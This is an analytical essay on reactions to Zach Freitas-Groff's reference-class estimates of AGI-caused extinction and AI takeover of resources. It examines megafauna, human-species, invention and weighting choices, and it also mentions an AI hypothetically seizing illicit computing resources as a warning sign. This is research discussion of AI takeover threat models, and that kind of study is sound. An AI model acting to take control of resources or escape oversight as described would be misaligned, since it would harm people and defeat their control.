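# Reception and criticism of Zach Freitas-Groff's reference-class priors on AGI catastrophe

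## What the essay estimated and who responded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work humans can do. Some researchers worry that a system well beyond human ability could kill everyone or take control of the world's resources, and people have long argued about how likely that is. Much of the argument is about how an advanced AI would behave. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff instead collected past events that somewhat resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI (an AI system more capable than humans in all areas), looked up how often they ended in extinction or in a transfer of resources, and used those frequencies as starting probabilities. To the author's knowledge, nobody had tried this before.

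The essay won a prize, but few people responded to it in writing. The direct responses are ten comments on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), a few remarks in the thread that announced the prize, and scattered later mentions. Other critics have attacked this kind of forecast in general without mentioning Freitas-Groff, and their objections may still apply to the essay.

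### Forecasting from similar cases

An insurer can estimate how likely a new customer is to crash from how often other drivers in the same city crash. If the insurer also knows the customer's age and type of car, a narrower group will give a better estimate. The group is the *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the future one that their frequency helps predict it. If 4 in 100 of those drivers crashed last year, the *base rate* is 4%. An insurer who knows nothing else about the customer will start from 4%, and this starting estimate is the *prior*. If the customer turns out to drive a taxi at night, the insurer raises the estimate.

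The insurance example comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay whose authors reject the method for AI. Forecasters call this method the *outside view*. An insurer taking the *inside view* would reason from the details of the case, such as the customer's eyesight and daily route.

Freitas-Groff's case for the outside view rests on the psychology of forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner noted in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Freitas-Groff wanted to give people base rates to start from.

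### Two outcomes and six groups of past cases

The first outcome is human extinction. The second, which Freitas-Groff calls takeover, is the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI comes to control, whether or not humans are worse off as a result. Extinction is narrower than existential risk, which also covers permanent and drastic losses short of extinction, such as humanity losing all say over its future. Takeover is broader, because an AI that ran much of the economy might leave people better off.

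Six groups of past cases supply the numbers. Some bear on both outcomes and some on only one.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of newly intelligent species. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other great ape that had driven anything extinct. So the spreadsheet also includes the human figure divided by the eight species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by the roughly 450 species of primate, which gives about 0.1%. The group also includes invasive mammals, because they bring sudden new capabilities to an ecosystem even if they are not especially intelligent. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. For takeover, the same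 group includes figures such as the share of land that humans use, which is about half.

Human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, but an AI might act much faster, so Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two assumptions about speed. The first is that an AI would move at the pace of a biological species, which reduces the human-based figures for the first fifty years to zero. The second is that the amount of computation sets the pace, in which case fifty years is enough for the full effect.

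The second group, known extinction threats, covers asteroids, exploding stars, engineered pandemics and other dangers for which there are estimates with some empirical basis. Even the largest estimate, for bioterrorism, is only 0.056% over fifty years. It comes from extending the record of small attacks along a power law (a curve on which very large events are rare but never impossible), which gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 90,000 that an attack kills all eight billion people.

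Past inventions raise an awkward problem, because no invention has ever caused human extinction and the raw base rate is therefore zero. Freitas-Groff gets around this with a standard statistical device, the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to pretending that one has already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate is

0.5 / (*n* + 1), or equivalently 1 / (2 + 2*n*).

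One version of the count includes nine categories of invention that might have looked threatening in their day, and the formula then gives 1/20, or 5%. Counting individual inventions instead lowers the figure to 0.6%. Freitas-Groff notes that deciding which inventions would have looked threatening is a matter of judgement. The takeover estimate uses a similar count of inventions that did transform the world.

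The essay uses governments and corporations only to estimate the chance of takeover. It treats an organisation as, in a sense, more intelligent than any one person because it pools many minds. Government spending is about 44% of American GDP, and governments employ about 18% of workers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Freitas-Groff admits that it is hard to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to the people in it.

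Freitas-Groff trusts the last two groups least. For AI systems to date, Freitas-Groff took a public database of AI incidents, fitted curves to the handful of recorded deaths, and extended the curves to eight billion deaths. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as forcing a square peg into a round hole. The takeover figures for the same group come from consultants' and bankers' forecasts of automation. For product defects, the spreadsheet covers car recalls, withdrawn drugs and recalled meat. Its entries range from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, to about 2 in 10 billion, the chance of death from meat.

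The table gives the fifty-year averages for each group, with the arithmetic mean first and the geometric mean second.

| Group of past cases | Extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.69% / 0.524% | 5.99% / 0.0141% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.00539% / 0.000365% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% / 29.4% |
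| Past inventions | 3.94% / 2.78% | 13.67% / 9.17% |
| AI systems to date | 0.0718% / 0.139% | 30.5% / 55.8% |
| Product defects | 2.29% / 0.0645% | no estimate |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean here is calculated by multiplying the odds together, taking a root, and converting the result back into a probability. Very small estimates lower it a lot. For two estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value.

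Both averages also depend on subjective weights. Freitas-Groff starts by weighting entries equally, then reduces the weights of those that largely duplicate each other, and occasionally departs from equal weights where the intuitive case for an entry seems strong enough. Among the groups, species get the most weight, known extinction threats the second most, and the rest far less. Readers who disagree are welcome to copy the spreadsheet and change the weights.

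### The headline numbers

The essay puts the chance of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an ordinary average of about 4% and another kind of mean of about 0.03%. For AI control of the resources humans now have, the range is 5% to 60%, with an ordinary average of about 16% and the other mean at about 26%. These ranges are meant to cover different ways of reading and combining the groups. Single entries for extinction in the spreadsheet vary more widely, from zero to 67%.

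The fifty-year estimates are supposed to cover the first fifty years of superhuman AGI, but the summary presents them as the risk by 2070. The two periods match only if superhuman AGI arrived at about the time Freitas-Groff was writing. If it arrives later, fewer of those fifty years fall before 2070, so the chance of extinction by 2070 should be lower than the chance within fifty years of arrival.

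Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk of extinction is not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone feels compelled to act because of a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but that most of the reference classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. Freitas-Groff was most surprised that AI control of resources seemed far more likely than extinction. On this account, the probability of existential catastrophe should lie somewhere between the two.

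Freitas-Groff calls the essay a "rough, non-academic exercise", admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model at times, and asks readers to adjust the priors using their own judgment and not to treat them as the final word. The roughness shows in the tables, which give a weighted average of 30.5% for AI's share of the economy although the smallest estimate listed for it is 34.3%. A weighted average cannot be lower than every estimate in it. Freitas-Groff expected to revise the document and still wrote of revising it in a later copy, where the headline numbers were unchanged.

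### The forum post and the prize

Freitas-Groff posted the summary on the EA Forum with a link to the full document. An archived copy of the post shows 95 karma (the site's tally of readers' votes) and ten comments, three of them Freitas-Groff's own replies. In the others, readers ask about extinct human species as a reference class, warn against a false sense of security, and ask what extinction and takeover would mean for the value of the future. No commenter goes through the spreadsheet or disputes the weights.

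The essay does not seem to have been cross-posted to LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Searches by title, author and username found no version there. The prize announcement also suggests there isn't one, since it directs readers to LessWrong for comments on two other winning entries but not on this one.

The prize came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. According to Jason Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the funder wanted considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it could be. It received 135 entries and chose six winners. Freitas-Groff won one of the two second prizes, worth $37,500. David Wheaton won the other for an essay arguing that AI systems are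 unlikely to become deceptive by default.

The judges said that a prize did not mean they endorsed every argument or conclusion in a winning entry. They liked some entries for arguing clearly for something the judges did not believe. Schukraft added that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. It is unclear from the announcement which of these remarks, if any, applied to Freitas-Groff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in the discussion of the results that readers could not do much with the list of winners without knowing which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected.

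In the comment with the most votes in that discussion, Chris Leong asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's mind. Judging by the winners, Leong thought the funder was probably less worried than before. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had no single view on such questions, and that even among the judges the entries should not be read as "collectively moving our views a ton". The contest had asked for the best challenges to the funder's worldview, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was. Schukraft's answer covered the six essays together and left open whether Freitas-Groff's estimates had changed any one judge's mind. Another commenter asked whether any entry had changed a panellist's mind and how, but got no answer in the thread.

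Most of the remaining discussion was about other winners, especially an essay on interest rates that had won a first prize. One commenter, Muireall, wrote that Wheaton's was the only one of the six they had really been aware of. Mowshowitz considered reviewing the winning entries and set up prediction markets on whether each review would be worth the time. He responded to one and said that, without unexpectedly good feedback, he did not anticipate engaging with the other four, including Freitas-Groff's. Only Zach Stein-Perlman, whom Freitas-Groff had thanked for pointers or feedback on the document, specifically criticized Freitas-Groff's essay, calling it very weak evidence even if basically right.

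## Whether past cases can inform a forecast about an unprecedented technology

"Very weak evidence" could mean two things, which people often confuse. A critic may think that the fate of the mammoths has nothing to do with AI, so learning about it should not change anyone's estimate, or that it is relevant but counts for little next to everything else people know about AI. Forecasters have no reason to start from past cases if those cases are irrelevant, but if other evidence merely outweighs them, forecasters should still start from them and then show how far the other evidence moves the estimate.

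### The argument for starting from base rates

Freitas-Groff's first premise is that the outside view tends to be more accurate. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote about decisions in organisations, and Tetlock's forecasters showed their skill on subjects such as geopolitics. On such subjects, people can eventually compare the forecast with what happened.

The second premise is that a method with a good record on such problems is the best one to try on a new one. Freitas-Groff adds that outside-view forecasts usually feel wrong, even in areas where they work. Feeling that it is absurd to compare AI with an invasive rat is therefore not much of an objection by itself.

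The third premise is that superhuman AGI belongs, at least loosely, to some classes of events whose outcomes people can count. Freitas-Groff defends this mainly by claiming that most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general. One example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. If that holds for a superhuman AI, it should also hold to some extent for newly intelligent animals, and biologists have records of what those animals did.

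The essay quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith using a fact about animals to weaken an argument about AI. People sometimes argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI would likewise control the fate of humans. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice.

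From these premises, Freitas-Groff concludes that forecasters should take the base rate as a prior and then adjust it by asking what odds ratio each further argument implies. The essay's higher average, a 4% chance of extinction, is the same as odds of 1 to 24. Suppose a reader thinks an argument for doom is ten times as likely to hold up in a world where AGI will kill everyone as in a world where it won't. The odds become 10 to 24, or about 29%. If the reader starts from the essay's lower average of 0.03%, the same argument raises the chance only to about 0.3%. Getting above 50% takes evidence worth a factor of more than 24 from the higher average and more than 3,300 from the lower one.

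Freitas-Groff also notes that other researchers have used past frequencies to estimate extreme risks. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, used the record of biological attacks to estimate the existential risk from bioweapons. Superhuman AGI has no such record, so the third premise is much harder to defend for AI than for bioweapons, and most of the critics attack it.

### Two objections that the essay answered in advance

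Freitas-Groff calls *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a post by the prominent AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most dramatic criticism of reference classes. By his account, much of the post is about people who use a reference class to end an argument. They name a class, cite how often the outcome occurred in it, and dismiss every detail of the case as the sort of thing that misleads forecasters. The claim that the outside view works even when it feels wrong makes this worse, because it gives them an answer to any objection.

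Freitas-Groff replies that people should use reference classes to start a conversation. This is a fair answer to the complaint about misuse, and Freitas-Groff does ask readers to adjust the essay's numbers. But the reply leaves open whether these particular classes are a good place to start. A bad starting point can do harm even if discussion continues, since people who adjust from a number often don't adjust enough. Freitas-Groff counts this anchoring in favour of reference classes, arguing that they anchor people in roughly the right place, but that only helps if the classes are the right ones.

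The other objection is *reference-class tennis*, in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. In one exchange on LessWrong, a commenter described seeing people defend a 95% chance of doom by using the class of all occasions on which something more intelligent emerged. They argued that, by this standard, 95% was a less overconfident estimate than 5%. The commenter thought this would persuade nobody who was still unconvinced, because such people tend to class warnings about AI with crackpots' and scammers' claims that the world is about to end. Another user replied that this second class may be a sensible shortcut for people who have barely thought about AI, but not a general rule for reasoning about the question.

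Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning." One of three replies is that some classes are more plausible than others. That is true, but people judge plausibility by thinking about how AI would behave, so the choice of class still depends on the inside view. Another reply is that the spread of frequencies across many classes suggests a reasonable range. This depends on who collected the classes, and Freitas-Groff says the essay has probably left some out, which might fall outside that range.

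The last reply is better because listing the classes side by side shows which of them a high or low estimate depends on. The ordinary average for extinction is 6.69% in the group of newly intelligent species and about 0.005% in the group of known extinction threats, more than a thousand times lower. A reader who thinks that AGI is nothing like a new species can see how much the estimate changes without that comparison. The two sides may still disagree, but they will know that they disagree about whether the comparison holds.

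### Reasons that may outweigh the base rates

For each group of past cases, the essay lists reasons for and against trusting it. One commenter on the forum post found the opposing reasons "overpowering" and worried that the numbers would give people a false sense of security. The commenter singled out three of these reasons: the biological causes of extinction may differ from the ways an AGI would cause it, intelligent species may be different in kind from a superhuman AGI, and an AGI is likely to do more damage than an accident because it is an agent. The commenter added that an AGI could threaten all carbon-based life, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machines from corroding.

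Only the last of the three reasons is a reason to think the risk is higher than the base rate, because an AI with the goal of killing people might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. The other two are reasons to trust the animal record less, and they are as consistent with a lower risk as with a higher one. The oxygen example describes a way everyone could die, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to have that goal or be able to achieve it.

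Freitas-Groff had also answered the point about biological causes in the full essay. New species drive others extinct through disease, predation and over-harvesting, and an AGI might do none of these. But Freitas-Groff treats them all as examples of a broader pattern, in which a species expands into an ecosystem and uses it without regard to its neighbours. An AGI that used resources without regard to humans would fit that pattern. This makes the comparison easier to defend but also looser, because the frequency in the animal record comes from the specific causes, and the broad pattern doesn't show how often an AI would behave that way.

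The worry about false security is partly about how people interpret small probabilities. In a second comment, the same person said that the default outcome of AGI is doom, and that people who think the risk is about 1% may find it reasonable to go ahead for a 99% chance of utopia. The commenter pointed out that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million deaths in expectation. The essay's averages of 0.03% and 4% likewise come to 2.4 million and 320 million expected deaths, so a reader who feels safe after seeing them has misread them. The complaint is stronger if the true risk is far above 4%, but it then depends on the evidence for doom, which the two comments only sketch. Freitas-Groff replied three times under the post, but not to this commenter.

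Stein-Perlman gave even less detail in the discussion under Schukraft's announcement, saying they had engaged only shallowly with three or four of the winning entries and apologising for criticising without giving reasons. They said that explaining was not worth the effort and that the comments on the posts themselves probably explained the criticisms well enough. The comments on Freitas-Groff's essay did not. The closest to such a criticism is the "overpowering" comment, which is a few sentences long.

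Stein-Perlman called the base rates very weak evidence "even if basically right", so the objection seems to be that they should change people's views only slightly. Stein-Perlman also praised some quantitative work on when powerful AI will appear, including Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report, which estimates how much computation such an AI would need by comparison with biology. Freitas-Groff cites the same report as reference-class forecasting "in some sense", so both seem to accept some forecasting by comparison. Stein-Perlman may simply think that comparisons with brains are better evidence about when AI will arrive than comparisons with mammoths are about whether it will kill people.

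Stein-Perlman commented because Open Philanthropy had high status, and people might defer to its choices or put the winning essays on reading lists. The user zchuang replied that this was a complaint about a community that defers too much, and that the funder had already warned readers against treating the winners as a sign of its settled taste. Stein-Perlman denied having any view about deference, and said that a prize is evidence that an essay deserves attention and the comment was meant as evidence that these essays didn't. Stein-Perlman admitted that such evidence would normally be weak, because the judges had read the essays much more closely, but doubted that a closer reading would remove the concerns. That is reasonable as advice about what to read, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to check whether the concerns are right.

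### Whether AI extinction has a reference class at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They criticize the method without naming Freitas-Groff. But the attempts they dismiss include using animal extinction as a reference class for human extinction, and Freitas-Groff gives that class the most weight.

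Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecast from past cases is reliable only to the extent that the new case will come from a similar process. Coin tosses meet this condition almost perfectly. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder. Tetlock used the example of Greece leaving the euro, which looked unique in 2015 because no country had done it. It could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and Tetlock thinks forecasters can learn something from such classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than anything in politics, and that animal extinctions and past accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

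The first half of that reply does not affect Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures, which assume that superhuman AGI already exists, but the point about losing control does affect them. Mammoths did not build humans and could not train them or switch them off, so their extinction is poor evidence about how well such precautions work.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insights. If so, past cases carry some information, and the dispute is about whether it is enough to support a numerical estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is whether it is enough to justify a government in restricting people's freedom, and they don't object to academic forecasts of AI risk. Someone could accept all of their policy argument and still use Freitas-Groff's priors to organise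 their own thinking, but would have more trouble accepting Freitas-Groff's claim that reference classes offer a "non-speculative" case for concern, because the choice of classes is itself speculative. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty also weakens their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

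Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is against the second premise, that a method with a good record elsewhere is the one to trust here. If someone who predicts elections very well announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, their record on elections would be no reason to believe it. Even a record on similar questions would not help much when the probabilities are tiny. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Freitas-Groff's lower average for extinction is 0.03%, so no realistic test could show that using base rates makes people more accurate in that range, or that reasoning about the details of AI does.

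Freitas-Groff's method compares well with the way people usually argue about AI. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people often use analogies as arguments, which gives the false impression of a specific and credible model of AI. A LessWrong user commenting on the post suggested that reference classes may be a more systematic kind of analogy that leaves less room to pick whichever comparison suits one's side. The user warned that people can still choose and weight the classes to get the answer they want. To address this, they proposed searching for classes systematically and checking how the estimate changes under different weights, and said Freitas-Groff's essay had done something like this. They also suggested breaking the problem into parts, since there may be better evidence from past cases for a single step towards catastrophe than for the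 whole.

An EA Forum post criticizes the exemption from comparison with the past that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Its author argues that people would not think of exempting the internet or a political event, and that exempting superintelligence makes claims about it impossible to test against data. This is a fair warning to anyone who uses the lack of precedent to defend a confident prediction of doom, but it does not justify a poor comparison.

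### When evidence cannot correct the prior

Forecasters often worry little about where they start, because new evidence usually brings people with different priors together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that this does not happen for a catastrophe without precedent. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

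The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other. Suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI will be fatal and another thinks there is a 10% chance. If an uneventful year before superhuman AGI arrives is equally probable under both theories, the ratio for such a year is 1, and neither estimate changes. Some evidence may even move their estimates further apart. If a new model finds many serious security flaws, the first person may conclude that capabilities are outpacing control, while the second may expect the warning to lead governments to act.

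The author contrasts this with asteroids. Nobody has watched an extinction-sized asteroid hit the earth, but observations of orbits bear directly on the chance of an impact, so astronomers with different priors reach similar estimates. The author also states that the argument does not depend on the lack of a reference class. Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have the problem.

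If the argument is right, the prior matters more than usual, because later evidence will not correct a bad one. That is a reason to choose it carefully and in public, as Freitas-Groff tried to do, and to distrust any single figure, since people with different theories of AI will prefer different reference classes. Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is easier to defend on this view than either average.

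The post overstates its case when it says that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. If one theory gives a 90% chance of extinction within fifty years of superhuman AGI and another gives 1%, fifty years of survival would be about ten times as probable under the second. Someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the first would end up near even odds. But this evidence would arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to build the system.

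To get evidence sooner, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends that rival camps agree in advance on a warning sign and on what it would mean. One suggested sign is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Most of Freitas-Groff's classes cannot provide such a test because both camps already know the outcomes, such as the extinction of the mammoths. The record of AI incidents grows every year, but Freitas-Groff gives it far less weight than the animal record and says that estimating extinction risk from it requires judgment calls that are hard to defend.

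## Which past cases should count, and how much the choice changes the answer

The longest exchange under the forum post was about a comparison the essay had left out. A commenter named Linch suggested that humans facing AI are less like mammoths facing humans than like other human species facing *Homo sapiens*, because the two sides' niches seem closer. Humans and elephants mostly need different things, but two human species would need much the same food and shelter. Linch conjectured that AIs might compete with humans for resources in a similar way.

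Freitas-Groff basically agreed and had already looked into it. The true rate was very unclear, but by a rough count *Homo sapiens* might have driven one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals, to extinction. Freitas-Groff considered that rate, 5.6%, close to the essay's averages for species of roughly 0.5% to 6%, and so gave the species group more weight, but left human species out of the spreadsheet because the number was too uncertain to add anything. The count excluded *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, because the evidence seemed too rough. Including it would make the rate 2 in 18, or 11%.

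### Which human species met *Homo sapiens*

Some of the 18 species died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so they can't show what happens when a more capable human species arrives. Yet the count includes them as if they had met *Homo sapiens* and survived. The essay's megafauna figure doesn't have this problem, because it covers animals that were alive when humans arrived.

Nobody in the thread recalculated the rate without the early species, but published dates make it possible. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) lists six human species besides *Homo sapiens*, four of which overlapped with it in time. The list leaves out the Denisovans, an extinct Asian population that interbred with *Homo sapiens* and so must have overlapped with it too.

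Human species that lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens* did not necessarily meet them. According to Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues (2020), in *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change*, the last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java about 112,000 years ago, some 50,000 years before *Homo sapiens* got there. They also date the last *Homo heidelbergensis* sites to well before *Homo sapiens* left Africa. The table shows how the rate changes as these species are removed.

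| Human species counted | Number | Only Neanderthals driven out | Neanderthals and *H. floresiensis* driven out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genus, by Freitas-Groff's rough count | 18 | 5.6% | 11% |
| Alive at the same time as *H. sapiens*, on the dates in van Holstein and Foley | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| The same four and the Denisovans | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Without *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis* | 3 | 33% | 67% |

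The figure of 18 is open to dispute because biologists disagree about where one human species ends and the next begins. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* reports an odd pattern in the human fossil record but leaves open whether it is real or came from "overenthusiastic taxonomic splitting".

### Climate, competition and interbreeding

Linch also asked whether Freitas-Groff really found climate a credible cause of these extinctions. Linch recalled that scholars had once blamed climate for the loss of the megafauna too, but that most now blame humans. Freitas-Groff accepted that humans killed off the megafauna but wasn't sure the same was true of other human species, most of which had disappeared much earlier. He said climate seemed to have the most support in the literature, and that the paper by Raia and colleagues seemed to be the best on the topic.

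Researchers combined a reconstruction of past climates with 2,754 dated archaeological records. For each *Homo* species, they compared the range of climates it occupied in each period with the range over its whole existence. In the three species that died out without descendants (*Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals), the range shrank suddenly just before extinction, and the researchers concluded that climate change was the primary factor in these extinctions.

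This supports Freitas-Groff less than it appears to. Raia and colleagues left out *Homo floresiensis* and the Denisovans because their fossil records were too limited. Of the species they studied, they thought only the Neanderthals could have competed directly with *Homo sapiens*, and that competition probably made the Neanderthals' situation worse. The magazine Sapiens reported that the Neanderthals lost about a quarter of their climatic niche, while the other two species lost more than half of theirs. The evidence that climate contributed to extinction is therefore strongest for species that *Homo sapiens* probably never met.

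More recent research has not established a single cause. Van Holstein and Foley note that extinctions within *Homo* came both before and after major cooling, which climate alone does not easily explain. They suggest innovative species may have replaced their competitors, but did not test this directly against climate. Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, mapped the habitat available to Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* and found that enough good land remained through the climate swings to rule out climate stress as the only cause. But the two species preferred slightly different habitats, so competition may not have been the main cause either. *Homo sapiens* may have played a larger part in western Europe, while Neanderthals in the southeast were more exposed to chance events and absorption.

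The difference in habitats also weakens Linch's comparison, which depends on the two species having wanted the same things. The comparison draws on competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that two species can't coexist for long in the same niche. A footnote in the essay mentions the principle, and Freitas-Groff noted that it resembles some arguments about AGI but did not appear to have much empirical support.

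Freitas-Groff also kept the count low because some human species may have merged with *Homo sapiens*, and only species that died off counted as extinct. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation*, a review of how Neanderthals coped with cold, describes them as extinct even though some of their genes survive in people today. Interbreeding could explain much of their disappearance. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) models small groups of Neanderthals that repeatedly took in a few newcomers from a much larger *Homo sapiens* population. In the model, neither species had any advantage, yet *Homo sapiens* genes replaced almost all the Neanderthal ones within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

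In a simplified case where newcomers make up 5% of a group's parents in each wave, the Neanderthal share of the group's genes falls to 95% after one wave and to about 5% after sixty.

The model shows only that absorption could have been enough. The Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population* reports that researchers inferred from late Neanderthal DNA that the population fell drastically between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. A collapse within 3,000 years looks more like dying off than slow absorption, although interbreeding had begun much earlier.

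If absorption did explain the Neanderthals' disappearance, Freitas-Groff's definition would reduce the count from 1 in 18 to zero. That would be a mistake in a forecast about AI, because humans can't have children with an AI system and so couldn't survive one by being absorbed in this way. Dropping absorbed species from the class would make more sense than counting them as survivors. Without the Neanderthals and Denisovans, the last row of the table would contain only *Homo floresiensis*, and one species whose cause of extinction is unknown isn't enough to estimate a useful rate.

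### Dividing the human record by other apes

The species group has a similar problem with its denominator, because the essay also includes the 50% loss of megafauna divided by eight great ape species (6.25%) and by 450 primate species (0.11%).

Freitas-Groff divides the human figure because humans may be a special case, since other primates also have sizable frontal lobes, and some use tools, but they haven't caused extinctions. If the other seven great apes each count as zero, the average for the eight is one-eighth of the human figure. Freitas-Groff also uses the number of primates as a rough stand-in for the number of species with relatively large brains, including some marine mammals.

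In support, the essay cites the remark about chimpanzees and mice in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith did not derive a rate from it, and he considered it a more important difference that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans can shape the AI systems they build. He still thought creating agents much more intelligent than humans called for extreme caution.

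The human record is the closer comparison because the essay is about an AI more capable than humans in all areas, including whatever abilities let humans spread across the world, and gorillas don't have those abilities. Freitas-Groff partly concedes this in the essay's final section, noting that the special case is probably also the most intelligent species, so the threat from AGI could be larger still. Dividing by eight makes sense if the question is what a randomly chosen great ape does to its neighbours. It is reasonable to discount a figure that comes from a single species, but having only one case doesn't make eight or 450 the right number to divide by.

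The division also explains much of the apparent agreement between the two species counts. Freitas-Groff's 5.6% for human species is low because it includes species that never met *Homo sapiens*, and the megafauna entry of 6.25% is low because it includes apes that never drove anything extinct. Without those cases, the rates rise to between 20% and 67% for human species and about 50% for megafauna, so they still roughly agree.

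The figure varies by region even before it is divided by eight. Freitas-Groff reports that humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares the sudden arrival to the worry that AI might advance very fast, so a reader who shares that worry has a reason to start from the higher range. Divided by eight, the two ranges become about 8% to 10% and 1% to 3%.

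### How many inventions looked dangerous

The essay's estimate for *n* threatening inventions, 0.5 / (*n* + 1), depends on what counts as threatening. Working backwards from the results, the three counts are about 81, 9 and 7:

- 81 individual inventions give 0.6%.
- 9 categories of invention give 5%.
- About 7 inventions give 6.3%. For this count, Freitas-Groff worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past ones would have seemed as dangerous.

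The tenfold range comes entirely from how many past cases are counted, since none of them ended in extinction. The starting assumption also affects the estimate. An equally common rule adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival to the record, instead of half of each, which gives 1 / (*n* + 2). Under that rule, nine categories give 9% instead of 5%, and 81 inventions give 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

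A short record of survival also rules out very little. Freitas-Groff calculated the highest risk per invention that would still leave at least a 1% chance of no extinction. For nine categories, it is about 40%, because 0.6⁹ is about 0.01. For 81 inventions, it is 5.5%. Someone who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of killing everyone holds a view consistent with the nine-category record, but would have to explain why AGI is much more dangerous than a typical invention on the longer list.

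### Weights and averages

Freitas-Groff's overall average probability of extinction within fifty years is 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.032% using the geometric mean, a more than hundredfold difference from the same reference classes. No commenter tested how much the weights contribute to this difference. The table gives a rough test by applying different weights to the five group averages, leaving out the essay's upper limits for inventions.

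| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff's own | 3.75% | 0.032% |
| All five groups equal | 2.6% | 0.087% |
| Half on species, the rest shared equally | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| No species, the other four equal | 1.6% | 0.055% |
| No known extinction threats, the other four equal | 3.2% | 0.34% |

The arithmetic mean stays between 1.6% and 4.1%, so these weights matter little to a reader who uses it. The geometric mean is far more sensitive to them. If all the groups start with equal weights, removing asteroids, exploding stars and the other known threats makes it about four times as large, because that group's estimates are so small. Freitas-Groff gives the group the second-highest weight, which helps explain why the essay's geometric mean is the lowest in the table.

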